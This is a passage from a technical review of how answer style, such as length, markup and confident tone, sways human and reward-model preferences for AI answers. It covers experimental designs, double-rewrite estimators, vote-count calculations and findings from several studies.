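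Experimenters can also check whether raters noticed the change. Imai and Nakamura point out that people may perceive the same feature of a text differently, and that researchers can ask them about it directly. A question such as "Which answer seemed longer?" is best asked after the vote, or put to a separate group, because asking it first would draw attention to length. The replies help researchers judge the strength of the edit, but they aren't randomized. A rater may call an answer long because it was boring, so adjusting the votes for perceived length could bring back the confounding that the experiment was meant to remove.

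### Side by side, or against a third answer

In the simplest design, raters see the two versions side by side and say which they prefer. If style doesn't matter, each version should win half of the votes that aren't ties.

Alternatively, an experiment can keep a third answer fixed and randomly choose which of the two versions to compare with it, as in the earlier coin-toss example with the egg answers. This is closer to an arena, where the answers being compared differ in content as well as style.

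Bharadwaj and colleagues and Soumik showed the two versions side by side. The *JudgmentBench* follow-up was closer to the third-answer design, because the better document stayed the same while the weaker one went from shorter to longer. But the researchers didn't randomize which weaker document the lawyers saw. The same lawyers judged the original pair first and the new pair later, so they may have remembered the earlier document or changed their standards, and either could have contributed to the difference.

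Showing the two versions side by side can make the manipulated attribute stand out more than usual. The versions share their facts and mistakes, so raters have little besides style to judge. In an arena, answers also differ in accuracy, detail and tone, and these differences compete with bold text for raters' attention. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the relationship between some features and people's choices differed between their rewritten pairs and ordinary preference data. They suggest that isolating the features may have made them "more salient" to raters.

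Asking raters to compare two versions of the same answer could make the estimated effect too large or too small for an arena. It may be too large because a rater with no other reason to choose may follow a slight preference for bullets that would never decide an ordinary vote. But padding is easy to recognize next to a version that gives the same facts in a third of the words. An arena voter never sees that version and may mistake the padding for thoroughness, so the estimate could also be too small.

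Instructions can draw further attention to style. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their participants to pay close attention to the "content and formatting" of the answers and required a written justification. In *When More Words Say Less* (2026), a study of image descriptions, the researchers warned participants in the instructions that a long description might contain less information than a short one, because raters often use length as a shortcut. The warning suits a study of how informative descriptions are, but it would spoil an attempt to measure how often arena visitors take that shortcut.

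The third-answer design also has a weakness, because its result depends on which rival answer is used. A rival that wins about half of the time is best, because improvements barely show when the original version already wins nearly every vote. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both designs should give the same effect in log odds, so running both on the same answers would show how much the side-by-side display changes people's reactions.

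How ties are counted also affects the result, especially when two versions have the same content. Suppose 100 raters compare them, and 60 choose "tie", 24 choose the formatted version and 16 choose the plain one. The formatted version wins 60% of the votes if ties are excluded, but only 54% if each tie counts as half a win. Both figures are correct, but comparing the experiment with arena results requires treating ties the same way in both.

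### Blinding and random order

Researchers can hide from raters which version is the original, which AI model wrote it and what the study is about. They can't hide the formatting, because its effect is what the experiment measures. Adding some pairs of answers that differ in accuracy or tone would make the purpose harder to guess. Bharadwaj and colleagues limited each online participant to three comparisons per study, which left them little opportunity to spot a pattern.

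It is also better if the raters aren't the researchers, who know the hypothesis even when the answers appear in random order. Soumik was one of only two annotators whose choices counted in the study's human comparison of markdown and prose. Three members of Bharadwaj's team judged the pairs that tested vague writing, because the questions required expert knowledge.

Randomizing the order of the two answers protects against annotators who favor one side of the screen. A third annotator in Soumik's study chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because Soumik had randomized the order, the votes split into 14 for markdown and 16 for prose. Soumik excluded them as careless. If the markdown version had always come first, all 30 votes would have gone to markdown, and including them would have raised markdown's share from 57% to 71%.

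### Double rewriting

Double rewriting deals with off-target changes, such as GPT-4o fixing typos, which randomizing the order can't correct for. It compares two rewritten texts, so both have had their typos fixed. Reber and colleagues developed this method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), for the numerical scores of reward models.

Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. Each answer either has the attribute under study (*w* = 1) or lacks it (*w* = 0). For length, a long answer has *w* = 1 and a short one *w* = 0. Re(*y*, 0) is a rewrite of *y* without the attribute, and Re(*y*, 1) is a rewrite with it.

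The *single-rewrite estimator* compares each answer with its rewrite and averages the differences:

$$\tilde\delta = \begin{cases} R(x, y) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x, y) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

In both cases, the estimated effect is the score with the attribute minus the score without it. But only one of the two texts has been rewritten, so the difference also includes the effects of everything else the rewriter changed.

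The *double-rewrite estimator* replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

The full algorithm has five steps:

1. Label each answer as having or lacking the attribute.
2. Rewrite each answer to reverse the attribute.
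3. Rewrite the result to restore the attribute.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it.
5. Average the differences separately for answers that originally had the attribute and for answers that lacked it.

The first average estimates the effect among answers that have the attribute, or ATT (average treatment effect on the treated). The second estimates the effect among answers that lack it, or ATU (on the untreated). The overall average effect, or ATE, weights them by the numbers of answers, *n*₁ and *n*₀:

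$$\widehat{\mathrm{ATE}} = \frac{n_1\,\widehat{\mathrm{ATT}} + n_0\,\widehat{\mathrm{ATU}}}{n_1 + n_0}$$

The original text never enters the final comparison. It only provides the starting point for the rewrites.

### Why the errors cancel

To show when this works, Reber and colleagues divide an answer's properties into three parts. *W* is the attribute under study, *Z* covers everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and *ξ* covers everything it might change by accident, such as spelling.

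They first assume that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may fix typos always or only sometimes, but it must be equally likely to fix them when lengthening a text as when shortening one. Formally, each rewrite draws a new *ξ* from the same distribution.

The second assumption is that the score is a sum, with the accidental changes in a separate term:

$$R = R_{W,Z}(x, W, Z) + R_\xi(x, \xi)$$

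Fixing the typos must therefore raise the score by the same amount in a long answer as in a short one.

For an answer that originally had the attribute, let *ξ*′ be the accidental properties after the first rewrite and *ξ*″ those after the second. The expected difference in scores is

$$\begin{aligned} E[\delta] &= R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) + E[R_\xi(x,\xi'')] - R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) - E[R_\xi(x,\xi')] \\ &= R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) \end{aligned}$$

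The two terms for accidental changes cancel because *ξ*′ and *ξ*″ have the same distribution, leaving only the effect of the attribute. The same argument works for answers that originally lacked the attribute.

The theorem states that, under these assumptions, the estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased (correct on average over repeated samples) and √n-consistent. The second property means that the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers halve it. The theorem also requires that scores be bounded, that the answers be an independent random sample, and that the population contain answers with and without the attribute.

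The first assumption requires that a text GPT-4o has rewritten twice be no more altered, on average, than one it has rewritten once. This is plausible for typos, which the first rewrite removes, but less so if each rewrite makes the writing a little blander or drops another detail. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can give correct estimates under some conditions, but they don't claim that those conditions always hold.

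### The typo example and other tests

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to a reward model. They then added typos only to reviews that did start with a vowel. One review, with typos in 30% of its words, received these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
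|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great to see smoe of…") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite ("Great to see some of…") | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite ("It was great to see some of…") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of starting a review with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. It is this large because the reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, and GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither text in the comparison has typos.

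Across the dataset, too, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words. So did the naive estimate, which compares the average scores of original reviews that do and don't start with a vowel. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In the second test, Reber and colleagues estimated how length affects the score from a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Length should have little effect on this score. They selected about 9,000 reviews in several ways, so that the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among the positive ones and fell from 50% to zero among the negative ones. As this correlation between length and positivity grew, the naive estimate rose steeply. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward while the double-rewrite estimate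 stayed flat.

These tests support the method, but the true effect was about zero in both, so a procedure that wiped out every effect would also have passed. A third test partly addresses this problem. Reber and colleagues measured the effect of helpfulness on a reward model's scores, which should be positive, while varying how often helpful answers were also complex. The double-rewrite estimate was positive and fairly stable, whereas the naive estimate grew as the correlation between helpfulness and complexity increased. This shows that the correlation has little effect on the double-rewrite estimate, but not that the estimate is the right size, because the true effect was unknown.

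### When a person does the scoring

A person who compares two answers gives a vote, not a score, and the probability of a vote can't be a simple sum of effects because it has to stay between 0 and 1. Reber and colleagues say their results extend easily to functions that return a relative preference between two answers. For votes, the closest equivalent is to assume that the effects of style and accidental changes add up on the log-odds scale, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

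The accidental changes then no longer cancel exactly. Suppose a style edit adds 0.40 to the log odds, which on its own would give the edited version 59.9% of the votes. Suppose also that accidental differences between the two rewrites add 1 to the log odds in half of the pairs and subtract 1 in the other half. The edited version would win 80.2% of the time in the first half and 35.4% in the second. The average is 57.8%, which is in the right direction but slightly too small.

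The log-odds version of the assumption can also fail. A stiff phrase that bothers no one in a short answer may become tiresome in a long one. Also, a person who sees two texts judges each in light of the other, whereas a reward model can score each one separately.

Lost information is a bigger problem. Suppose a language model shortens the 200-word egg answer and drops the note on altitude. The shortened text contains no trace of the note, so when the model is asked to lengthen it again, it may add a story about breakfast instead. Voters would then compare two answers without the note, and the experiment would no longer measure the effect of lengthening the answer that people originally saw.

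When the original answer is short, the model may add facts as it lengthens the answer and remove them as it shortens it again. Double rewriting can't cancel these changes because they depend on the direction of the rewrite, which the first assumption rules out. The result is closer to the total effect of lengthening. Sometimes the added facts remain after the second rewrite. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened a brief list of the advantages of solid-state drives, and the final version still had an added remark about compact devices. Double rewriting is therefore most useful for cancelling changes that happen in both directions, such as typo fixes, and it doesn't replace a check of the facts.

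Bharadwaj and colleagues used the method with human raters. For each of five features, including length and structure, they had GPT-4o add the feature to an answer and then remove it. Raters compared the two rewrites for 100 prompts per feature. Because GPT-4o always added the feature first, the comparison follows the formula for estimating the feature's effect on answers that lack it.

In their appendix, the prompt for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery and contains nothing about lists or formatting. This may be only an error in the appendix. If the researchers used that prompt, the supposedly plain answers may have kept much of their formatting, and the comparison would be a weaker test of structure than it appears.

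Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. Majority voting exaggerates differences compared with single votes. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the structured version, the majority will choose it in about 65% of pairs. To compare such results with those from an arena, researchers need the individual votes.

### How many votes are enough

Small effects require many votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation for the number of independent, decisive votes in a side-by-side comparison:

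$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. The *z* values come from the normal distribution and depend on how cautious the test is. A two-sided test at the 5% level gives 1.96. Power is the probability of detecting an effect that is really there, and 80% power gives 0.84. For a true win rate of 56%, δ is 0.06, so

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4 \times 0.06^2} \approx 540$$

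The table gives approximate numbers of votes. The last column is for the third-answer design, where the plain version wins half the time and the edited version wins at the rate shown.

| True win rate | Side by side, 80% power | Side by side, 90% power | Third answer, 80% power (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 260 | 770 |
| 56% | 540 | 730 | 2,160 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 | 3,120 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 | 19,600 |

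The third-answer design needs about four times as many votes because it compares two estimated win rates. The extra votes may be worthwhile if the aim is to predict what happens in an arena, since a busy arena can collect 20,000 votes.

LMSYS's 2024 coefficient for length implied that an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win 56.2% of the time. An experiment with several hundred votes could detect an effect of that size. The coefficient for lists implied a win rate of only 50.8%, which would take more than 30,000 side-by-side votes to detect.

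Many experiments are much smaller. With one vote on each of 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a result of 56% is compatible with anything from 46% to 66%. Soumik's 60 human votes have a margin of about 13 points. As Lee emphasizes, finding no difference in a study this small doesn't show that people are indifferent.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the effect before choosing the sample size. But 50 votes give a margin of error of about 14 points, so the estimate could easily be far off. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest effect worth knowing about and collect enough votes to detect it.

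All these numbers assume independent votes. If several people judge the same pair, their votes tend to agree because they are reacting to the same text. Votes from one person also tend to agree if that person generally likes lists. When votes come in groups of *m* with a correlation of ρ within each group, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With three votes per pair and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4, which raises the number of votes needed from 540 to about 760. With 30 votes per rater and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45, and the experiment needs more than 1,300 votes. Lee found that correlation within prompts made almost no difference in Arena's data, where prompts rarely repeat. Researchers running rewriting experiments often reuse prompts and raters on purpose, so they can't rely on that finding.

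The best way to limit the problem is to recruit many raters, use many prompts and collect few votes from each combination. The analysis should also account for any remaining repetition. The *JudgmentBench* follow-up had 300 judgments from only 12 lawyers, so it calculated margins of error by repeatedly resampling lawyers, keeping each lawyer's votes together, instead of resampling single votes. The resulting 95% interval for the change in the win rate was 30 points wide, about twice as wide as if all the votes had been independent. Even this interval doesn't account for similarities between judgments about the same legal task.

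## What people chose when experimenters changed the style

Few experiments have had people judge the same content at two lengths. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues ran the most careful one at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and reported it in *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (2025). Participants judged researchers' reviews of each other's papers instead of AI answers.

### Padding a text without adding information

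Goldberg and colleagues chose one review of each of ten papers and lengthened each one by hand, taking care not to improve it. They repeated the headings of the review form as opening sentences, copied the reviewer's summary into other boxes, wrote out the multiple-choice answers as text and pasted in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They randomly gave each of 458 volunteers either the original or the padded version of one review and asked for a quality rating from 1 to 7. All the volunteers had reviewed other papers for the conference or overseen their reviewing. They didn't know the experiment was about length.

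The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. If we pick one person who rated the padded version of a review and one who rated the original, the padded version gets the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half (95% interval 60% to 69%). The figure was 65% among ordinary reviewers and 61% among the people who oversee them, a difference that could easily be chance.

The 64% comes from comparing people who each saw one version, so it is not a win rate. The padding would have been easier to spot if they had seen both versions side by side.

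The volunteers also rated the reviews on four narrower criteria, each on a five-point scale. Padding had the largest effect on whether a review seemed to cover everything it should (0.83 points) and the smallest on whether it seemed to show an understanding of the paper (0.25 points). Part of the effect on coverage may be reasonable, since a pasted abstract does describe the paper. The margin of error doesn't include how much the effect might vary with texts other than these ten reviews.

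This is good evidence that padding can make a text seem better, even to people who know the subject. The size of the effect may be different for AI answers, because a conference reviewer is expected to be thorough, while someone who asks an AI how long to boil an egg may just want a number.

### Longer answers, some of them wrong

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether length could outweigh accuracy. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six ways: correctly, or with one minor factual error, several minor errors, several major errors, spelling mistakes, or grammatical mistakes. One answer with major errors, on coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Each kind of answer came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't follow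 the instructions.

Two groups compared the answers in pairs and could declare a tie. The crowd consisted of 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged 5,280 pairs and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each verdict. The experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, who judged 200 of the same pairs. They were more careful readers than the crowd, but not necessarily specialists in the topics. Wu and Aji converted the votes into Elo ratings, in which a gap in points means the same as in an arena:

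| Answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

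The longer version has the higher rating in every row for both groups. The average gap is 93 points for the crowd and 154 for the experts, equivalent to win rates of about 63% and 71%. Wu and Aji give no margins of error, but by a rough calculation from the number of comparisons, a single rating could be off by about 20 points for the crowd and 100 for the experts. Both average gaps are too large to be chance, but the experts' preference for length may not be stronger than the crowd's.

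The two groups disagreed about long answers with major errors. The crowd rated them above short correct answers, by 1025 to 970, which gives the long answers an expected win rate of 58%. The experts rated the short correct answers higher, by 1029 to 892, which gives the short answers an expected win rate of 69%. There were so few expert votes that their 137-point gap could just barely be due to chance, but the difference between the groups is harder to attribute to chance.

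Wu and Aji write in the abstract of the version published in 2025 that answers with factual errors received better ratings than short or ungrammatical ones. This fits the crowd's view of minor errors well, but the experts rated long answers with bad grammar more than 200 points above long answers with major errors.

GPT-4 wrote the long and short versions separately, and a 100-word answer can hold more advice than a 50-word one. Wu and Aji also note that level of detail was one of the judging criteria. The experiment therefore measures roughly the total effect of lengthening, including the effect of any added advice, and the results would look much the same if people valued only that advice.

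In a further round of votes, Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The crowd rated the longer correct answers 93 points higher on accuracy than the shorter ones, and the experts rated them 140 points higher, even though neither version contained errors. Perhaps longer answers seemed more reliable, or raters counted completeness as part of accuracy. Either way, asking people to rate accuracy on its own did not remove the influence of length.

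### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are more willing to believe longer answers by asking them how likely an AI model's answer was to be correct. This measures confidence rather than preference, since someone can believe an answer and still wish it were shorter or explained more fully.

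In the main experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 answers to exam-style multiple-choice questions or trivia questions. Each answer came with one of nine explanations, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the AI model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest were a single sentence that gave no reasons, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

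People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The data were 25 times more probable if the two lengths differed in their effect than if they did not (a Bayes factor of 25). People were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none (a Bayes factor above 100).

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a person gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that was probably noise. So the long explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers.

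These explanations gave reasons for the answer, so they were not padding, but most participants didn't know enough to check them. On the multiple-choice questions, people who overruled the AI model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A voter in the same position might choose the longer of two answers because it seemed more likely to be right, although participants in this experiment did not make that kind of choice.

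Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people did with an answer. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI model called Theta. The questions were hard, and in a pilot fewer than half of people had answered each one correctly. Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and came with or without three links to sources. Kim and colleagues randomized which combination each person saw for each question. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

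| What people saw | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta was right and gave no sources, an explanation raised the odds that people agreed with it by about 82% (95% interval 26% to 164%). People also agreed more often with wrong answers that came with an explanation, even though three of the twelve explanations for these answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

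Kim and colleagues also collected measures that are closer to preference than agreement is. When Theta's answer was correct and came without sources, adding an explanation lowered the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%. It also raised their rating of how well Theta justified its answer from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7, which is unsurprising because the shorter version offered no justification. As in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the longer answers had more content, so the result supports the idea that people like getting reasons but doesn't show whether they like extra words.

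Unlike the explanations, sources on their own made people less likely to follow Theta when it was wrong, although only about 28% of people opened a source. Kim and colleagues used real pages relevant to the question, so they didn't test whether irrelevant citations also sway people, as the search-arena votes suggested.

### Confident and complex wording

An answer can also sound more reliable because of its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo used hidden instructions to change the tone of AI answers. Five AI models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and explained how to do things. Some answers were written with no extra instruction, and others with an instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simple enough for a child, or complex and technical. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the overall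 quality of the 1,500 answers, marked errors in them, and judged how assertive and complex they were.

The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, to estimate how many really contained errors. These are the percentages of answers marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the AI model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
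| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd found fewer errors in authoritative answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers found more. The researchers' sample contained only about 60 answers per instruction, so their figures have margins of error of around ten percentage points. They also knew what the experiment was about and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. Still, an authoritative tone seems to have made errors harder for the crowd to notice. Complexity had little effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported.

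Overall quality ratings were slightly higher for authoritative and complex answers, and lowest for cautious ones. The low ratings may be due to refusals and missing content rather than tone. The cautious instruction told models to respond as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, and the share of answers that refused the request rose from 3.5% to 24%. Answers that were not refusals could also lose their content. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe, but under the cautious instruction it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how ordinary gin is made.

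Hosking and colleagues also looked at length in a separate set of answers they had not manipulated. Quality ratings rose with length up to a point and then fell among the longest answers, which were more repetitive. This is only an association, but the arena data don't show a similar reversal.

In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) had participants adjust an answer's style until they had the version they liked best. Participants used sliders for nine features, including how rich the answer was in information and how it presented that information. The design is appealing because people can show that they want less of a feature as well as more. More extraverted participants, for instance, seemed to prefer less rich and less complex answers. But the experiment had only ten participants and three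 questions, with 162 usable choices after filtering. Chevi and colleagues call it preliminary, and it is too small to show which features people generally prefer.

### Markup alone

Markup should be the easiest feature to test without changing the content, but few experiments have done this with human raters. Seven searches of arXiv, one of PubMed and one of the wider web returned no experiment in which a sizeable group of people judged the same words with and without markup. The searches covered markdown, bullets versus prose, stripped formatting, answer length and company A/B tests, but were not exhaustive. Companies may also have tested markup this way without publishing the results.

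Soumik's human comparison comes closest. Markdown won 57% of the votes, but 60 votes are too few to rule out that people had no preference.

Results from AI judges are clearer. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, then switched to A once A had bold text or a list. In one of them, B was the more substantial answer. Soumik found that several AI judges also favored answers padded with filler. Neither result shows what people would choose, and the CHEEMS annotators did not share GPT-4o's preference for length.

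Some experiments have varied the layout of AI output in other ways. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) presented an AI system's reasoning as a debate transcript, a list of separate attempts with a vote count, or a graph. People answered 79% to 82% of comprehension questions correctly in all three formats. The graph took the least effort, 0.9 points less than the list on a five-point scale. But the formats contained different text, and the study measured understanding, not preference. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 12 people tried an AI health assistant that placed its answers either above its follow-up questions or in a separate column beside them. Six preferred the separate column, four preferred the single column, and one had no preference.

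Companies can test style on far more people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes A/B tests, in which a company gives a randomly chosen group of users a new version of its chat model and compares their usage with that of people using the old one. The developers also track how often answers are long blocks of text without proper structure. However, each test compares whole model updates or changes to the training recipe, so if people chat more after an update that also reduced these blocks, the test can't show that the formatting was responsible.

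Studies with other aims often change style by accident. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, people preferred an AI model's answer to a health question over a human's, and the two answers differed most in how appropriate people found their length. The AI answer was much longer and more structured, so the researchers could not tell how much of the preference was due to better communication. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested whether answers are more persuasive when they refer to the user's own background. Those references made the answers longer. Length was a mediator, and the effect of the references was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for it.

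*Trust Me on This* (2026) used pairs of answers in which one was objectively better, but many participants trusted the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. The experiment did not vary these qualities separately, so its results don't show which of them mattered. Extra detail is also partly a difference in content, not just style.

### Which attributes have experimental support

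The evidence that style affects preferences is strongest for length, although much of it comes from experiments in which longer texts also had more content. Goldberg and colleagues are the exception, but they tested reviews, not AI answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues and *JudgmentBench* also had people judge altered AI outputs, and the next section compares their results with observational estimates.

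| What changed | Direction of the effect | Tasks and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Padding, no new information | Higher quality ratings | Peer reviews, rated by researchers |
| Length and content together | Longer answers preferred | General questions, judged by crowd workers and educated readers |
| Longer explanation of the same answer | More confidence, whether the answer was right or wrong | Exam-style and trivia questions, judged by the public |
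| Adding an explanation | More agreement with the AI model | Hard factual questions, answered by the public |
| Authoritative instead of cautious tone | Fewer errors noticed, higher quality ratings | Summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, judged by crowd workers |
| Complex wording | Slightly higher quality ratings | The same tasks and raters as for tone |
| Spelling and grammatical mistakes | Lower ratings from the crowd, unclear among experts | General questions |
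| Bold, headers and lists | Not established | One comparison with 60 votes |

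## Where regression and experimental estimates diverge, and why

The most direct check on a style coefficient would be to randomize style within an arena and compare the regression and experimental estimates for the same voters and prompts. Neither Arena nor the French arena appears to have published such a test. A few smaller studies report both an association and an experimental effect. Depending on the study and the attribute, the association is larger than the experimental effect, smaller, about the same, or of the opposite sign.

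### Lawyers and longer documents

*JudgmentBench* had 51 practicing lawyers judge documents that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 30 legal tasks. The system prompt set the intended quality to excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including completeness, precision and analytical depth. Documents with higher intended quality were longer. In the median task, an excellent document was 1.38 times as long as a good one and 1.99 times as long as an intermediate one.

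Because of this, the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the 1,530 comparisons. In only about 11 comparisons did a lawyer have to choose between length and intended quality. A regression could still ask whether a bigger gap in length went with more wins:

| Gap in length (words) | Comparisons | Lawyers chose the better document |
|---|---|---|
| 3–337 | 383 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 383 | 67.1% |
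| 596–961 | 382 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 382 | 65.7% |

A logistic regression on the logarithm of the gap showed no clear trend (p = 0.206). Someone with only these data might conclude that the lawyers responded to quality and that length hardly mattered.

In the follow-up experiment, where the regenerated weaker document was the longer one, the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 41.1).

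The original data couldn't have shown this because they lacked overlap. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes each combination of a prompt and two answers as effectively a unique treatment, so any estimate has to borrow information from similar combinations. The original data had very few comparisons between a long, weak document and a short, excellent one, and more votes on the same kinds of pairs would not have filled that gap.

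*JudgmentBench* suggests that lawyers may react to which document is longer more than to how much longer it is. That would explain both the flat trend and the large drop. But the drop was 31.7 points for pairs of excellent and intermediate documents, where the gap in length was largest, and 19.2 points for pairs of excellent and good ones. The intervals overlap widely, so the experiment can't show whether the size of the gap matters.

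### Splitting the lawyers' preference into two parts

To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, the researchers assumed that regenerating a document reversed the contribution of length and changed nothing else. Let *L* be that contribution and *Q* the contribution of everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the difference between the two win rates gives *L*, and their average minus 50% gives *Q*:

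$$L = \frac{70.3 - 43.7}{2} = 13.3 \text{ points}, \qquad Q = \frac{70.3 + 43.7}{2} - 50 = 7.0 \text{ points}$$

About 66% of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. If the two documents had been equally long, the excellent one would have won 57% of the time. The 95% intervals are wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points for the part associated with length and from 0.7 to 13.2 points for the rest.

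The split also depends heavily on the assumption. If the extra space improved the weaker documents so much that the excellent ones lost 10 points, length would account for only 8.3 points of the original advantage, and quality for 12.0.

The assumption of symmetry could also be wrong in the other direction. If an intermediate document has 1,000 words and an excellent one has 1,990, the regenerated document would have 2,980. The excellent document is about twice as long as its original rival, but the new rival is only 1.5 times as long as the excellent document. If lawyers respond to relative length, being longer helped the excellent document more than being shorter hurt it. When the 31.7-point drop is divided in proportion to the relative gaps, length accounts for 19.8 points of the advantage over intermediate documents and quality for 4.6. Under the assumption of symmetry, length accounts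 for 15.8 points and quality for 8.6.

The 13.3 points are therefore closer to the total effect of lengthening an answer than to the effect of length with content held fixed. The researchers say that the split does not separate a bias towards length from substantive quality.

### Rewritten pairs and existing labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people's choices in their double-rewriting experiment with the labels in a dataset used to train reward models. In the experiment, the longer version won only 33.7% of the time, which matches 30 wins in the 89 pairs left after the researchers removed ties and evenly split votes from the original 100. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 44%, but it lies entirely below half. The version with more jargon won 20.9% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that people chose the version with more structure, such as lists,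 as often as reward models did, 89.5% of the time.

These figures are majority verdicts, but the appendix reports how often raters agreed, which allows a rough conversion to single votes. In an average length pair, 71.9% of the raters sided with the majority. If that share was the same whichever version won, and the other raters chose the losing version, the longer version received

$$0.337 \times 0.719 + 0.663 \times 0.281 \approx 43\%$$

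of the single votes. The same calculation gives these results for the other features:

| Feature | Majority verdicts for the version with more of it | Single votes (estimated) | Share preferred in existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 74% | 65.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 34% | 54.4% |
| Length | 33.7% | 43% | Not given |

The last column comes from 2,500 examples of the training data and counts only pairs in which exactly one answer had the feature. On majority verdicts, structure looks 24 points more popular in the experiment than in the existing labels. On single votes, that gap shrinks to about 8 points. For jargon, the two sources still show preferences in opposite directions.

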